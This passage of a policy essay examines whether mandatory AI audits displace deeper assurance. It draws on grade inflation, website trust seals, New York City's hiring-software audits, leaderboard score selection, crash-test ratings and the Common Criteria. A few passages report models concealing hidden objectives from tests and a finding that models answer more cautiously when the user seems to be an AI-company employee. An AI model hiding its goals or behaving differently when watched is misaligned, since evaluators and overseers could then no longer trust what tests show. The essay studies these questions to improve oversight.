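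Tougher graders may also move towards the norm when they see how others grade. *Information and Inflation* found that after Occidental College began showing instructors average grades across the campus, grades rose by 0.08 points more in courses with below-average grades than in courses with above-average grades.

### What Wellesley's cap cost its departments

Wellesley, a women's college near Boston, set a limit instead. From autumn 2004, the average grade in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students was not supposed to exceed 3.33, or B+, although professors could write to the administration to justify an exception. Science and economics courses mostly met this standard already, so *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) could compare changes in departments that had to lower their grades with changes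 in those that did not.

The cap lowered average grades in the affected departments by about 0.17 points relative to the other departments. Before the policy, about 29% of their grades were straight A's, and the cap lowered a student's chance of getting one by about 14 percentage points. Professors gave more B's but almost no additional very low grades, so the cap mainly spread out students who had been bunched at the top.

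Those departments also lost students. Their enrolment fell by about 18.6% relative to the other departments, and their number of majors by about 30%. Enrolment in advanced courses, which the cap did not cover, showed no such change at the time, so the cap probably caused the losses. But these figures overstate the departments' own losses, because a student who moves from sociology to economics lowers enrolment in one group and raises it in the other, and the comparison counts both changes.

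In the affected departments, the share of student evaluations that did not recommend the professor also rose, from about 5% to just over 7%. An auditor that tightens its standards alone could expect similar disapproval from its clients. Wellesley's students worried about competing with graduates of colleges that had not tightened their grading, and pointed to online job applications that rejected anyone with a grade average below 3.5. Butcher and colleagues call this risk "unilateral disarmament" and suggest that colleges act together.

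### What students did when every pass looked the same

Wellesley later adopted a policy much closer to equal acceptance. In autumn 2014 it began giving first-semester students only a pass or a fail, while instructors still recorded letter grades. *Making the (Letter) Grade*, by the same three economists, compared students who arrived before and after the change.

The recorded grades fell by 0.13 points, or 23% of a standard deviation. Students had also moved into science and mathematics courses, where grades are lower, so harder courses could explain the fall, as could worse teaching. The economists examined both explanations and concluded that the result was consistent with students making less effort, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *They deserve at least a “pass” for this one* (2022).

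Giving all passing students the same grade therefore made them more willing to try courses with tough grading, but it apparently also made them work less in those courses. A developer that gets the same certificate for a bare pass as for an excellent result has a similar reason to stop improving once it can pass. It might also be more willing to accept a strict auditor, but only if it was confident of passing.

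In a randomised experiment at Stanford, students who had access to a website showing past grades ended up with averages 0.16 points lower (*Knowing previous students' grades affects undergraduates' GPA, Stanford scholars find*, Stanford News, 2018). Mitchell Stevens, an education professor involved in the research, suggested in the same article that students who see that most people get A's "may invest a little less effort".

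### Harvard's limit on A's

Harvard's faculty approved a cap on A grades in May 2026. According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades*, A's made up 60% of undergraduate letter grades in 2025, compared with 24% about two decades earlier, and 85% of respondents to a student survey opposed the cap. *I Voted for the Cap on A's* (Rinard, 2026) reports that the share of A's in philosophy courses rose from 30% to 66% in ten years.

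From autumn 2027, most undergraduate courses at Harvard may give A's to no more than 20% of their students plus four, so a class of 100 can have 24 A's and a class of ten can have six. *Worried About the Grade Cap?* (Tobin, 2026) reports that the dean of undergraduate education has urged faculty to follow the cap already, and that several introductory courses have adopted it. It is too early to measure the results.

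Outsiders can check whether a school gives a fixed share of A's more easily than whether it grades honestly. But The Harvard Crimson's *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026) objects that giving the same distribution of grades in every course doesn't mean applying the same standard, especially in advanced courses that admit only excellent students. Chan and colleagues identify the same problem. In the example above, a school that gave exactly 30 A's every year would do slightly worse than one that sometimes inflated grades, because in strong years half its good students would get B's. If a regulator let AI auditors pass only a fixed share of systems, they would likewise have to fail some safe systems in a year when most were safe.

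Teachers can also avoid the cap by changing how they grade. Some performance-based courses may drop letter grades, according to The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to ‘Nudge'* (2026). The cap doesn't limit A-minuses, which could become the usual grade for most good work.

### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

Grades can become less informative without becoming misleading, but a lax certificate can actively mislead, as website seals show. In the 2000s, many websites paid an organisation such as TRUSTe for a seal to reassure visitors about their privacy. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared popular sites with and without seals, about half a million in all.

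Edelman judged the sites' behavior using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the messages sent to it. The software also installed the programs each site offered on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman disclosed being on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's tests |
|---|---|---|
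| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |

About 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy ones. A useful credential would be more common among trustworthy sites. Dubious sites had more need to reassure visitors than well-known shops did, and a lax check did little to keep them out. TRUSTe's clients also tended to run more complex sites, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways. When Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the difference was smaller but still statistically significant.

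TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants did not earn a seal and that every certified site had to change something first. This shows that TRUSTe did some checking, but not that it checked what visitors cared about. Its rules dealt mainly with disclosing how a site used personal data, and did not limit how much email a site could send or forbid bundled spyware. A site could therefore follow the rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. TRUSTe relied mostly on sites' self-assessments, and had revoked only two seals in ten years.

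BBBOnLine charged similar fees, up to $7,000 a year compared with TRUSTe's $7,999, but its check was stricter. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and follow about three dozen rules. Edelman found three untrustworthy sites among the 287 with its seal. At the rate for sites without a seal there would have been about seven, so the difference could be chance. At TRUSTe's rate there would have been about fifteen, and that difference is much harder to attribute to chance.

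TRUSTe's membership seems to have become less trustworthy as it grew. None of the 28 sites it certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006, assuming that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. BBBOnLine, which had a stricter privacy seal, later closed it to new applicants, apparently because few sites had chosen to join. TRUSTe may have crowded out the stricter seal, but BBBOnLine also had a backlog and slow approvals, and nobody knows how many sites would have joined it without TRUSTe.

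### When employers demand a higher credential

Employers can respond to an uninformative degree by asking for another one. In the first example, they could ask for a master's degree that costs an able worker another $20,000 and a less able one another $60,000. Only the able workers would get it, so employers could tell the two groups apart again. If employers also kept requiring the first degree from everyone, the same information would cost twice as much.

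| What employers ask for | Able worker spends | Less able worker spends | Can employers tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard degree | $20,000 | Nothing | Yes |
| Degree with an easy version | $5,000 | $15,000 | No |
| Easy degree, plus a master's for better jobs | $25,000 | $15,000 | Yes |

*Dynamic Estimation of the Incentive Schemes and Signalling Costs of Grade Inflation* (2024) describes a model in which inflated grades push some able students into graduate school to stand out. The paper lacks the data to estimate the model, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling* (Autor, 2016) makes the more general point that information from credentials can be worth less to society than it costs to produce. On this view, lenient grading leads to too much certification, and rigorous credentials survive but cost more to obtain.

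For AI, escalation is most likely where a few large customers understand the technology and would be harmed by a bad model. A bank that distrusts an ordinary certificate could refuse to sign a contract until the developer gives a stricter auditor access. The stronger evidence needs a name that customers recognise, such as a higher AI Assurance Level, and assurers who can produce it. It also needs the developer's cooperation, because a customer can't buy a deep investigation of a model without access to it, whereas a student can enrol for a master's without asking permission.

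Expert customers could also do without certificates. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2019) models a job market in which some employers can partly judge workers for themselves, and some able workers skip the credential and go to those employers. A careful AI developer might similarly let a large customer test its model directly. Rigorous work would continue, but smaller customers would see none of it, and the developers still seeking the public certificate could be the less careful ones.

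Rigour is more likely to disappear where a developer needs the certificate mainly to satisfy a regulator, or where a failure would hurt people who aren't its customers. The catastrophic risks covered by the Illinois law fall largely on outsiders, who have no contract through which to demand stronger evidence. Customers may demand stronger evidence about reliability or data security but give little attention to whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

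Customers may also ask for more certificates instead of better ones. Three document reviews cost a developer about three times as much as one, but reviewers who read the same files tend to miss the same faults.

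## What has been observed in AI audits and evaluations so far

Researchers have found many weak AI audits. These are evidence of crowding out only if the buyers would otherwise have had better audits, as in the earlier example of developer C.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

The longest record of audits comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 and was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

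The audit required by Local Law 144 is a fairly simple calculation. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share selected from each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest group's rate. For example, if a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 45 of 200 women, the rates are 30% and 22.5%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.75. A rule of thumb in American employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply by publishing its ratio, however low.

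Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor can investigate why a tool favours one group, but the law doesn't require it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe how their audit firm, Eticas, adapted its broader audit framework into software that automates the law's minimum tests. Crowding out could begin with a narrower product like this, but clients would also have to buy it instead of the broader one.

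### Why a missing audit is hard to interpret

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for audits from 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to job seekers. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The 95% of employers with no posted audit did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and outsiders can't check. An employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, might think its tool falls outside the law, might still be looking for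 an auditor, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because researchers can count the employers that complied but not the ones that should have. Of 26 employers that answered follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

Employers' discretion may also make the published results look too favourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A bad ratio could help someone sue the employer for discrimination, which might cost far more than the maximum fine of $1,500 a day. Even an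 employer that hires only one auditor can therefore be selective, publishing the audit if it likes the result and otherwise claiming that the law does not apply.

### The quality of the audits that employers did post

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports by 11 auditors. In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, so many employers did publish unfavourable figures. One audit can contain dozens of ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to count, so this is less of a contradiction than it seems.

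Many of the audits were poor. In 83% of them, the auditor lacked the sex or race of some applicants, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. The law let auditors use invented test data when there was too little real data, and in at least one case the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator. The law also let employers pool their data, so a company could post an audit that contained little or no information about its own hiring. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%.

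Nearly every audit covered only the groups named in the law, leaving out characteristics such as age and disability. We would expect this under equal acceptance, since employers got no extra credit for going further. But the collection starts when the law took effect, so we can't tell from it whether employers bought broader audits before then. It does contain a little evidence on whether employers switched auditors to get better results. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors to 13 of the 2023 reports, and almost all were by the same auditor as the earlier report. So employers don't seem to have switched much, though they may have chosen a lenient auditor in the first place.

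New York City did little to reject bad audits under its AI hiring law. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the state comptroller's review of enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 posted audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city hotline never reached the department.

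An employer could therefore post an audit that fell short of even the legal minimum and usually be treated the same as an employer whose audit met it. The department has since agreed to change its methods, for example by interviewing employers and watching demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. If it does, researchers could compare audits from before and after to see whether stricter enforcement leads employers to buy better audits.

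### Choosing the best score on a leaderboard

AI developers can also choose which results to publish. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score and rank the models. The scores measure what users like rather than safety, but they provide unusually good data on selective disclosure.

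*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, just before releasing Llama 4. To see how much luck could help, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

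LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores' margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer that publishes only its best score benefits from this noise. If a developer tested 27 identical copies of a model and each score had a margin of error of 20 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

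Estimates of how much a developer gains by testing several versions of a model vary widely. Singh and colleagues report that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points in their simulation, but elsewhere in the paper they give a gain of about 50 points for twenty versions. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new users vote. Both sides have an interest in the answer, because LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on it. LMArena also denies favouring large developers, and says any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for.

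Some of the gain is legitimate, because private testing helps a developer find its best version. The ranking misleads people when the score comes from luck or belongs to a model they can't use. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the Llama 4 model in second place was an experimental version that gave longer, more engaging answers than the public one. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many users assumed it was the version they would get.

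Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still allows developers to test several versions privately. But if a developer later releases one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The developer can't choose these votes, so they serve much the same purpose as the repeat pollution readings in Gujarat. Nothing in the dispute suggests that developers gave up more rigorous tests because they could get a good score on Arena.

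### Buyers in an experiment and companies in a simulation

In their experiment on choosing between good and bad AI systems, Erlei and colleagues also found that people who saw accuracy scores used AI no more often than those who saw nothing, but chose better systems when they did use it. A simple label on AI audits might likewise steer existing customers towards better assurance without attracting new ones. The experiment can't show crowding out because its sellers could not respond to what buyers did.

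*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six developers competing over 40 rounds for 51 groups of customers. An evaluator publishes test scores, and the developers, a regulator, investors and the media respond. In some runs the developers, investors and regulator follow fixed rules, and in others language models make their decisions.

The main question was whether evaluators should keep their tests secret so that developers can't train for them. In the language-model runs, secrecy narrowed the gap between test scores and customer satisfaction on 10 of 13 tests but widened it on three. One of the three tested clinical reasoning. Its secret version gave less credit for knowledge and more for general reasoning, where the developers were stronger, so scores rose although customers were no better served. Making a test harder to game can therefore make it less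 accurate if the secret version measures something different. Dave and colleagues chose how the secret tests differed from the public ones, so we can't tell from the simulation how often this happens in reality.

Dave and colleagues also simulated an evaluator that earns money from the developers it tests. They suggest that developers with large budgets might submit more versions and get inflated scores, which investors would then mistake for quality. But in a small comparison, this conflict of interest had opposite effects on market concentration in the rule-based and language-model runs. The simulation therefore does not reliably support the idea that conflicted evaluators help a few developers dominate the market. Dave and colleagues present it as a source of hypotheses to test, not a prediction about real markets.

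### Do governance rules reward surface tests?

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) makes the most direct argument that AI rules favour shallow evidence. Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, comparing the access an outsider would need to verify the required safety claims with the access outside evaluators normally get. In all seven cases they examined most closely, at least some claims needed more access than evaluators had.

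Seth and Sankarapu's main example is the claim that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective during a test gives the same answers as a model that doesn't have one, so no number of ordinary tests can settle the question. Evidence from inside the model might help. Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which simple detectors that read a model's internal activity caught 95% to 99% of its deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Goyal and colleagues found that detectors like these can do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies, and Seth and Sankarapu agree that such methods are not yet mature enough to verify that a model has no hidden objectives. They also accept that ordinary tests are often adequate for more limited claims, such as whether a model has a particular skill.

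Seth and Sankarapu blame what they call an "incentive gradient". Developers want to release models quickly, governments want their countries to compete, and simple tests are easier to run. All three pressures favour surface tests, and once one rule accepts them, later rules tend to be modelled on it. This explanation is plausible, but they say they have not proved it. Their rating of each rule also depends on their judgment of how much access an evaluator should expect.

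Seth and Sankarapu's examples of retreat from deeper checks don't establish crowding out either. California's SB 1047 would have required outside safety assessments, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53, which requires disclosure instead, therefore replaced a proposal and not audits that developers were already buying. Seth and Sankarapu also observe that some leading laboratories have scaled back ambitious research into how models work internally. But there is a technical explanation, since several studies found that one of the field's main tools performed worse than simpler methods. Meanwhile, voluntary testing by outside groups such as the UK institute, METR and Apollo was growing.

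### Developers that allowed more than the law required

The growth of outside investigations is the best evidence against the concern that developers will settle for weak safety evidence when regulators accept it. Four developers gave METR access to their internal models months before Illinois passed its audit law, and OpenAI later let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Despite their limits, both investigations went well beyond a document review.

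According to Krywko, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in September 2026 that outside evaluators should work inside frontier companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact sensitive or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. This is still a proposal, and critics quoted by Krywko doubt that a company will keep redactions that narrow.

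Amodei's stated motive is to make an industry-wide slowdown verifiable, because a company has more reason to slow down if outsiders can confirm that its rivals are slowing down too. Developers probably have other motives. They may want to find faults before an accident, look more careful than their competitors, or influence the standards that later become law. After a public incident, a developer also needs people to believe its account of what happened.

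Developers that want to find faults would still want to under a law that accepted weak audits, but the reward for looking careful could shrink, as it did for developer C. A developer that allows outside scrutiny to show that regulation is unnecessary may stop once regulation arrives. The voluntary investigations are therefore evidence that some developers value rigour, but not of how many would keep paying for it under a weak mandate.

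Some companies in New York also did more than the law required. Of the first 19 audit reports that Wright and colleagues found, five came from software vendors, which Local Law 144 does not cover. The vendors had a commercial motive, since their customers needed audits. This meant more companies were audited, but the audits weren't necessarily more thorough.

### A shortage of auditors

Shallow audits may also be common because few people can do deep ones. Krywko describes a shortage of qualified staff, and Chiodo thinks an audit team must match the development team role for role, which would mean each deep audit needs many specialists. Better methods are scarce too. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, reported that models gave more cautious answers when the user seemed to be an AI company's employee. The average effect was small, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads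 Transluce, told Krywko that newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the person. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," Steinhardt said.

A shortage of qualified auditors is a plausible explanation for narrow audits in frontier AI, where a developer might be willing to pay for a long investigation and find nobody able to carry it out. It is a poor explanation for the narrow audits in New York, because the calculations required there are simple enough to automate.

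A mandate could also make the shortage of auditors worse. Suppose 60 people are qualified to audit frontier models and a deep investigation occupies 20 of them for a year, so they can carry out three a year. If a new law requires ten companies to have a basic audit, and each audit occupies two people for a year, 40 people are left, enough for only two deep investigations. The basic audits would crowd out a deep investigation even if every developer still wanted rigorous work. Training more auditors would help in this case, but would do little if developers had stopped asking for deep investigations.

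### The data that would show displacement

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what outside assurance developers bought before and after a mandate. They would need to count all of it, because a company might get a basic audit for the regulator and a deeper one for its own use.

| What to measure, before and after a mandate | If developers stop wanting deep work | If auditors are scarce |
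|---|---|---|
| Depth: which claims the auditors tested for themselves | Falls at developers that used to buy more | Stays low, or falls as basic audits take up specialists' time |
| Hours: expert time spent on each developer | Falls while specialists have time to spare | Falls or stays low while specialists are fully booked |
| Access: models, records and staff open to the auditors | Developers offer less | Developers offer more than auditors have time to use |
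| Price of the same deep investigation | Falls, or auditors stop offering it | Rises |

Price is especially useful because it should move in opposite directions. But researchers would have to compare prices for the same work, because the average price of an audit could fall when more companies buy basic ones, even if no developer has given up a deep investigation.

Researchers could collect this data when the Illinois law's audit duty starts in 2028. The duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so researchers could compare developers above and below that threshold, before and after the duty begins. But there are so few frontier developers that one company's decision could change the result, so a detailed history of each company's audits might be more informative than an average.

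The record would also have to start well before 2028, because companies may change what they buy once they know a rule is coming, as some life insurers did before their capital charges changed. The six companies in the White House accord are about to hire auditors, so their earlier contracts would provide the cleanest baseline.

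## Giving more legal credit for deeper assurance

In the earlier example, developer C dropped rigorous assurance after a common certificate appeared, because some of its customers stopped paying for depth they could no longer see. A regulator could print the depth of each assessment on the certificate, using a scale such as the AI Assurance Levels (AALs). It could also give deeper assessments more regulatory credit.

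Printing the assurance level on the certificate might be enough for C. Rigorous assurance costs C $4 million more than weak assurance and now brings it only $3 million in other benefits, because its customers cut what they would pay for depth by $3 million. If printing the level reverses more than a third of that cut, C will buy rigorous assurance again. But customers have to notice the level, unlike the employers who never saw Cornell's published median grades. A and B didn't buy rigorous assurance even before the certificate existed, so they would probably need extra legal credit.

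### How large the premium should be

If printing the level has no effect, C needs $1 million of extra credit to choose rigorous assurance, B needs $2.5 million and A needs $3.5 million. The regulator can't see these figures, so it offers every developer the same premium. Suppose a deep investigation of C would be worth $20 million to outsiders, compared with $10 million for B and $1 million for A, because C builds the most capable model.

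| Premium, just above | Who buys rigorous assurance | Total premiums | Benefit to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | C | $1 million | $20 million |
| $2.5 million | B and C | $5 million | $30 million |
| $3.5 million | A, B and C | $10.5 million | $31 million |

Raising the premium from $2.5 million to $3.5 million costs another $5.5 million and brings outsiders only $1 million in benefits. Some of that money goes to B and C, which would have bought rigorous assurance anyway. Even if the regulator doesn't mind paying them, A's investigation requires $4 million of extra work and produces only $1.5 million in benefits, including A's own. The regulator should stop at $2.5 million and let A keep its weak assurance.

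A regulator could look for the right amount of extra legal credit by starting low and raising it until the developers it worries about most provide deeper assurance. This would be harder with only a few frontier developers, because each could wait for the regulator to offer more.

It may be cheaper to reduce the credit for weak assurance, because a developer's choice between weak and rigorous assurance depends only on the gap in credit between them. If weak assurance earns $7.5 million of credit instead of $10 million, B nets $7 million from either kind, so a slightly larger cut makes it choose rigorous assurance. The regulator doesn't have to raise the credit for rigorous assurance, and weak assurance is still worth having.

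These sums assume that C is certain to pass. If C sees a 10% chance of losing the entire credit because a rigorous assessor finds a fault, the premium it needs rises from $1 million to about $2.2 million. The regulator could lower that figure by letting developers keep the basic credit while they fix less serious faults.

### What the credit could consist of

Lower fees are the easiest credit to price, but a regulator can't waive $2.5 million in fees unless it charges that much. A stronger legal presumption that the developer took reasonable care could be worth far more to a company facing a catastrophic claim. But if the auditor missed the fault, people injured by that fault would find it harder to win compensation. Fewer inspections would save developers money but remove one of the checks that keep auditors honest during deep audits.

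Longer validity periods suit some findings better than others. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), who introduced the AALs in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its systems. They want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. A regulator could reasonably let a deep review of a company's governance stand for two years, but not a test of a model that the company updates every month.

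Permission for riskier uses is probably the best reward, because developers would then need the most evidence where mistakes would do the most harm. A developer might need AAL-1 to sell a writing assistant and AAL-2 to sell software that helps run a hospital. Governments could begin with their own purchases. Brundage and colleagues recommend requiring audits in public procurement, with particularly strong requirements for health and defence.

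### Why certifiers may prefer a simple pass

A certifier may choose not to publish grades unless required to. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that in some markets a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimal standard.

As a simplified example, suppose 100 sellers have products worth anything from nothing to $1 million, spread evenly, and buyers can't tell them apart. If the certifier publishes each product's exact value, it earns the most by charging $250,000. The seller in the middle has a product worth $500,000 and could sell it uncertified for $250,000, the average value of the worse half, so it will pay at most $250,000 for a certificate. Only the 50 sellers with the better products buy certificates, and the certifier earns $12.5 million.

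Now suppose the certifier gives all 100 products the same label, and buyers assume that any product without it is worthless. A labelled product sells for the average value, $500,000, so every seller will pay a fee just below that. The certifier earns nearly $50 million, and buyers learn almost nothing from the label.

Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Full disclosure is less likely when sellers decide what to reveal. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) concludes that simple pass/fail tests will probably dominate a market where sellers choose the test. Lawmakers who want graded AI certificates should therefore require them, since neither auditors nor developers can be relied on to offer them.

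Harbaugh and Rasmusen argue in *Coarse Grades* that coarse labels can leave people better informed than exact scores, because sellers with middling products are more willing to seek a pass than an unimpressive score. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard for low energy use, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its exact consumption. The argument is much weaker when the law requires an audit, as in Illinois, because developers can't avoid a mediocre grade by opting out.

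Another reason for caution is that a less precise label can make it easier to keep a certifier honest (Pollrich and Wagner, 2013, *Opacity and honest certification*). The insurers' finer capital scale had a related problem because it added boundaries at which a generous rating saved capital. A scale with two or three levels that auditors can clearly distinguish may work better than one with ten.

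### Hidden rejections and the lower tier

When certification has several tiers, each tier also affects the reputations of the others. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, model sellers who can apply to a demanding certifier and, if rejected, go to an easier one without disclosing the rejection. Their main example is academic journals, which rarely reveal the papers they reject.

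In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, half have excellent safeguards and half have merely acceptable ones, but none knows which group it is in. If they all go straight to the lower tier, a customer who sees a lower-tier certificate knows there is a 50% chance that the safeguards are excellent. If half of the developers try the upper tier first, 25 pass and 25 drop down. The lower tier then has 75 developers, 25 of them with excellent safeguards, so the chance falls to 33%. If everyone tries the upper tier first, it falls to zero.

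As more developers seek the upper tier, the lower tier's reputation gets worse, which gives the remaining developers more reason to seek the upper tier too. This could help AI assurance, since developers might seek a demanding assessment to avoid looking as if they had failed one. The effect could also fail to start, because a developer has less to gain from the upper tier while respected rivals are content with the lower one.

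In the model, publishing every rejection can leave customers knowing less. It makes trying for the upper tier riskier, so sellers may all settle for the lower tier, and nobody finds out which of them are excellent. Farhi and colleagues find that requiring disclosure of rejections never hurts sellers as a group and sometimes helps them, but can either help or hurt customers.

In the model, however, certifiers never make mistakes, so it leaves out developers who try several auditors until one wrongly passes them. Publishing failed audits is a good defence against that. As a compromise, auditors could report every failed attempt to the regulator in confidence, so that it can spot developers who shop around without giving developers another reason to avoid difficult audits.

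Customers may learn little from a widely used certificate. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) models firms that know their own value and can pay to publish a report, which investors read imperfectly. If only the firms with terrible news stay silent, investors think so poorly of silent firms that mediocre firms pay to publish too. Almost every firm may then buy an expensive, unreliable rating, and the paper uses this result to explain why ratings of companies' environmental and social records are popular. It also finds that quality controls on ratings may reduce voluntary adoption. A regulator that introduces stricter levels of assurance should therefore not judge them by how many developers volunteer.

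### What car safety stars can teach

Euro NCAP, a European crash-test programme, has rated new cars since 1997. Carmakers at first objected that the tests were too severe for any car to get the top rating, but a Volvo got it five months later. Carmakers still take part voluntarily, largely because good ratings help sell cars.

Euro NCAP's star ratings don't earn manufacturers any legal credit. The law sets separate minimum crash standards, so a car with a poor rating can still be legal to sell. A clear public grade may therefore reward manufacturers for exceeding the minimum even if regulators offer no reward of their own. The stars don't account for all the improvement in car safety since 1997, because the law and technology changed too.

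Euro NCAP has dealt with grade inflation by repeatedly making its tests harder and warning that ratings from different periods are not comparable. The Fiat Punto earned five stars for adult protection in 2005 and none when Euro NCAP retested it in 2017. An AI assurance level could likewise include the year of its method, so that nobody would mistake a 2027 AAL-2 for a 2030 one.

Car buyers care more about surviving a crash than about protecting pedestrians. Since 2009, Euro NCAP has combined occupant and pedestrian protection in one overall rating, so a carmaker can't earn five stars by protecting occupants alone. An AI grade could similarly combine catastrophic risks to outsiders with the reliability and data security that customers ask about. This would only work if customers cared about the overall grade, and many business customers are much less exposed to an AI model's failures than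 drivers are to a car's.

### Seven levels of security evaluation

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products such as firewalls and smart cards, is a closer precedent for the AALs. A vendor hires an accredited laboratory to examine its product, and a national agency reviews the laboratory's work. Governments use the resulting certificates to decide what they can buy. Traditionally, each product received an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) from 1 to 7, which described how deeply the laboratory had examined the product, not how secure it was.

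Evaluations at higher levels cost much more and take longer. In the early years of the American scheme, laboratories estimated that an EAL2 evaluation would cost $100,000 to $170,000 and take four to six months, while an EAL4 evaluation would cost $300,000 to $750,000 and take one to two years. Jackson (2007), in *The Common Criteria*, reports that aiming for EAL4 instead of EAL2 could also double the product's development time.

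Vendors that paid for a more rigorous evaluation did not always get more credit for it. From July 2002, American agencies had to buy evaluated products for national security systems. As the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes the rule in *Information Assurance* (2006), it did not name a minimum evaluation level, although agencies could specify how much confidence they wanted in a particular kind of product. Under an international agreement, countries recognised certificates up to EAL4, so a vendor that went higher could not count on foreign governments to credit the extra work.

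A new agreement in 2014 lowered the level of assurance recognized abroad. According to the Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products*, a certificate at EAL3 or above now counts abroad as EAL2 unless the product follows a collaborative Protection Profile, a shared specification for one type of product. For many vendors, EAL2 and EAL4 therefore became equal under the agreement. *CC Cert Stats 2019*, by the Spanish laboratory jtsec, counts the certificates vendors obtained five years later.

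| Level | Certificates in 2019 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | 6 | 2% |
| EAL2 | 56 | 15% |
| EAL3 | 16 | 4% |
| EAL4 | 73 | 20% |
| EAL5 | 51 | 14% |
| EAL6 | 27 | 7% |
| EAL7 | 0 | 0% |
| Protection Profile with no level | 135 | 37% |

Vendors seem to have paid attention to the ceilings. EAL2, the new ceiling, and EAL4, the old one, were both popular, while few vendors chose EAL3, which costs more than EAL2 and often earned no more recognition abroad. Still, about 41% of the certificates were at EAL4 or above, and *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) found that EAL4 with some added requirements was the most common rating among products certified through 2021.

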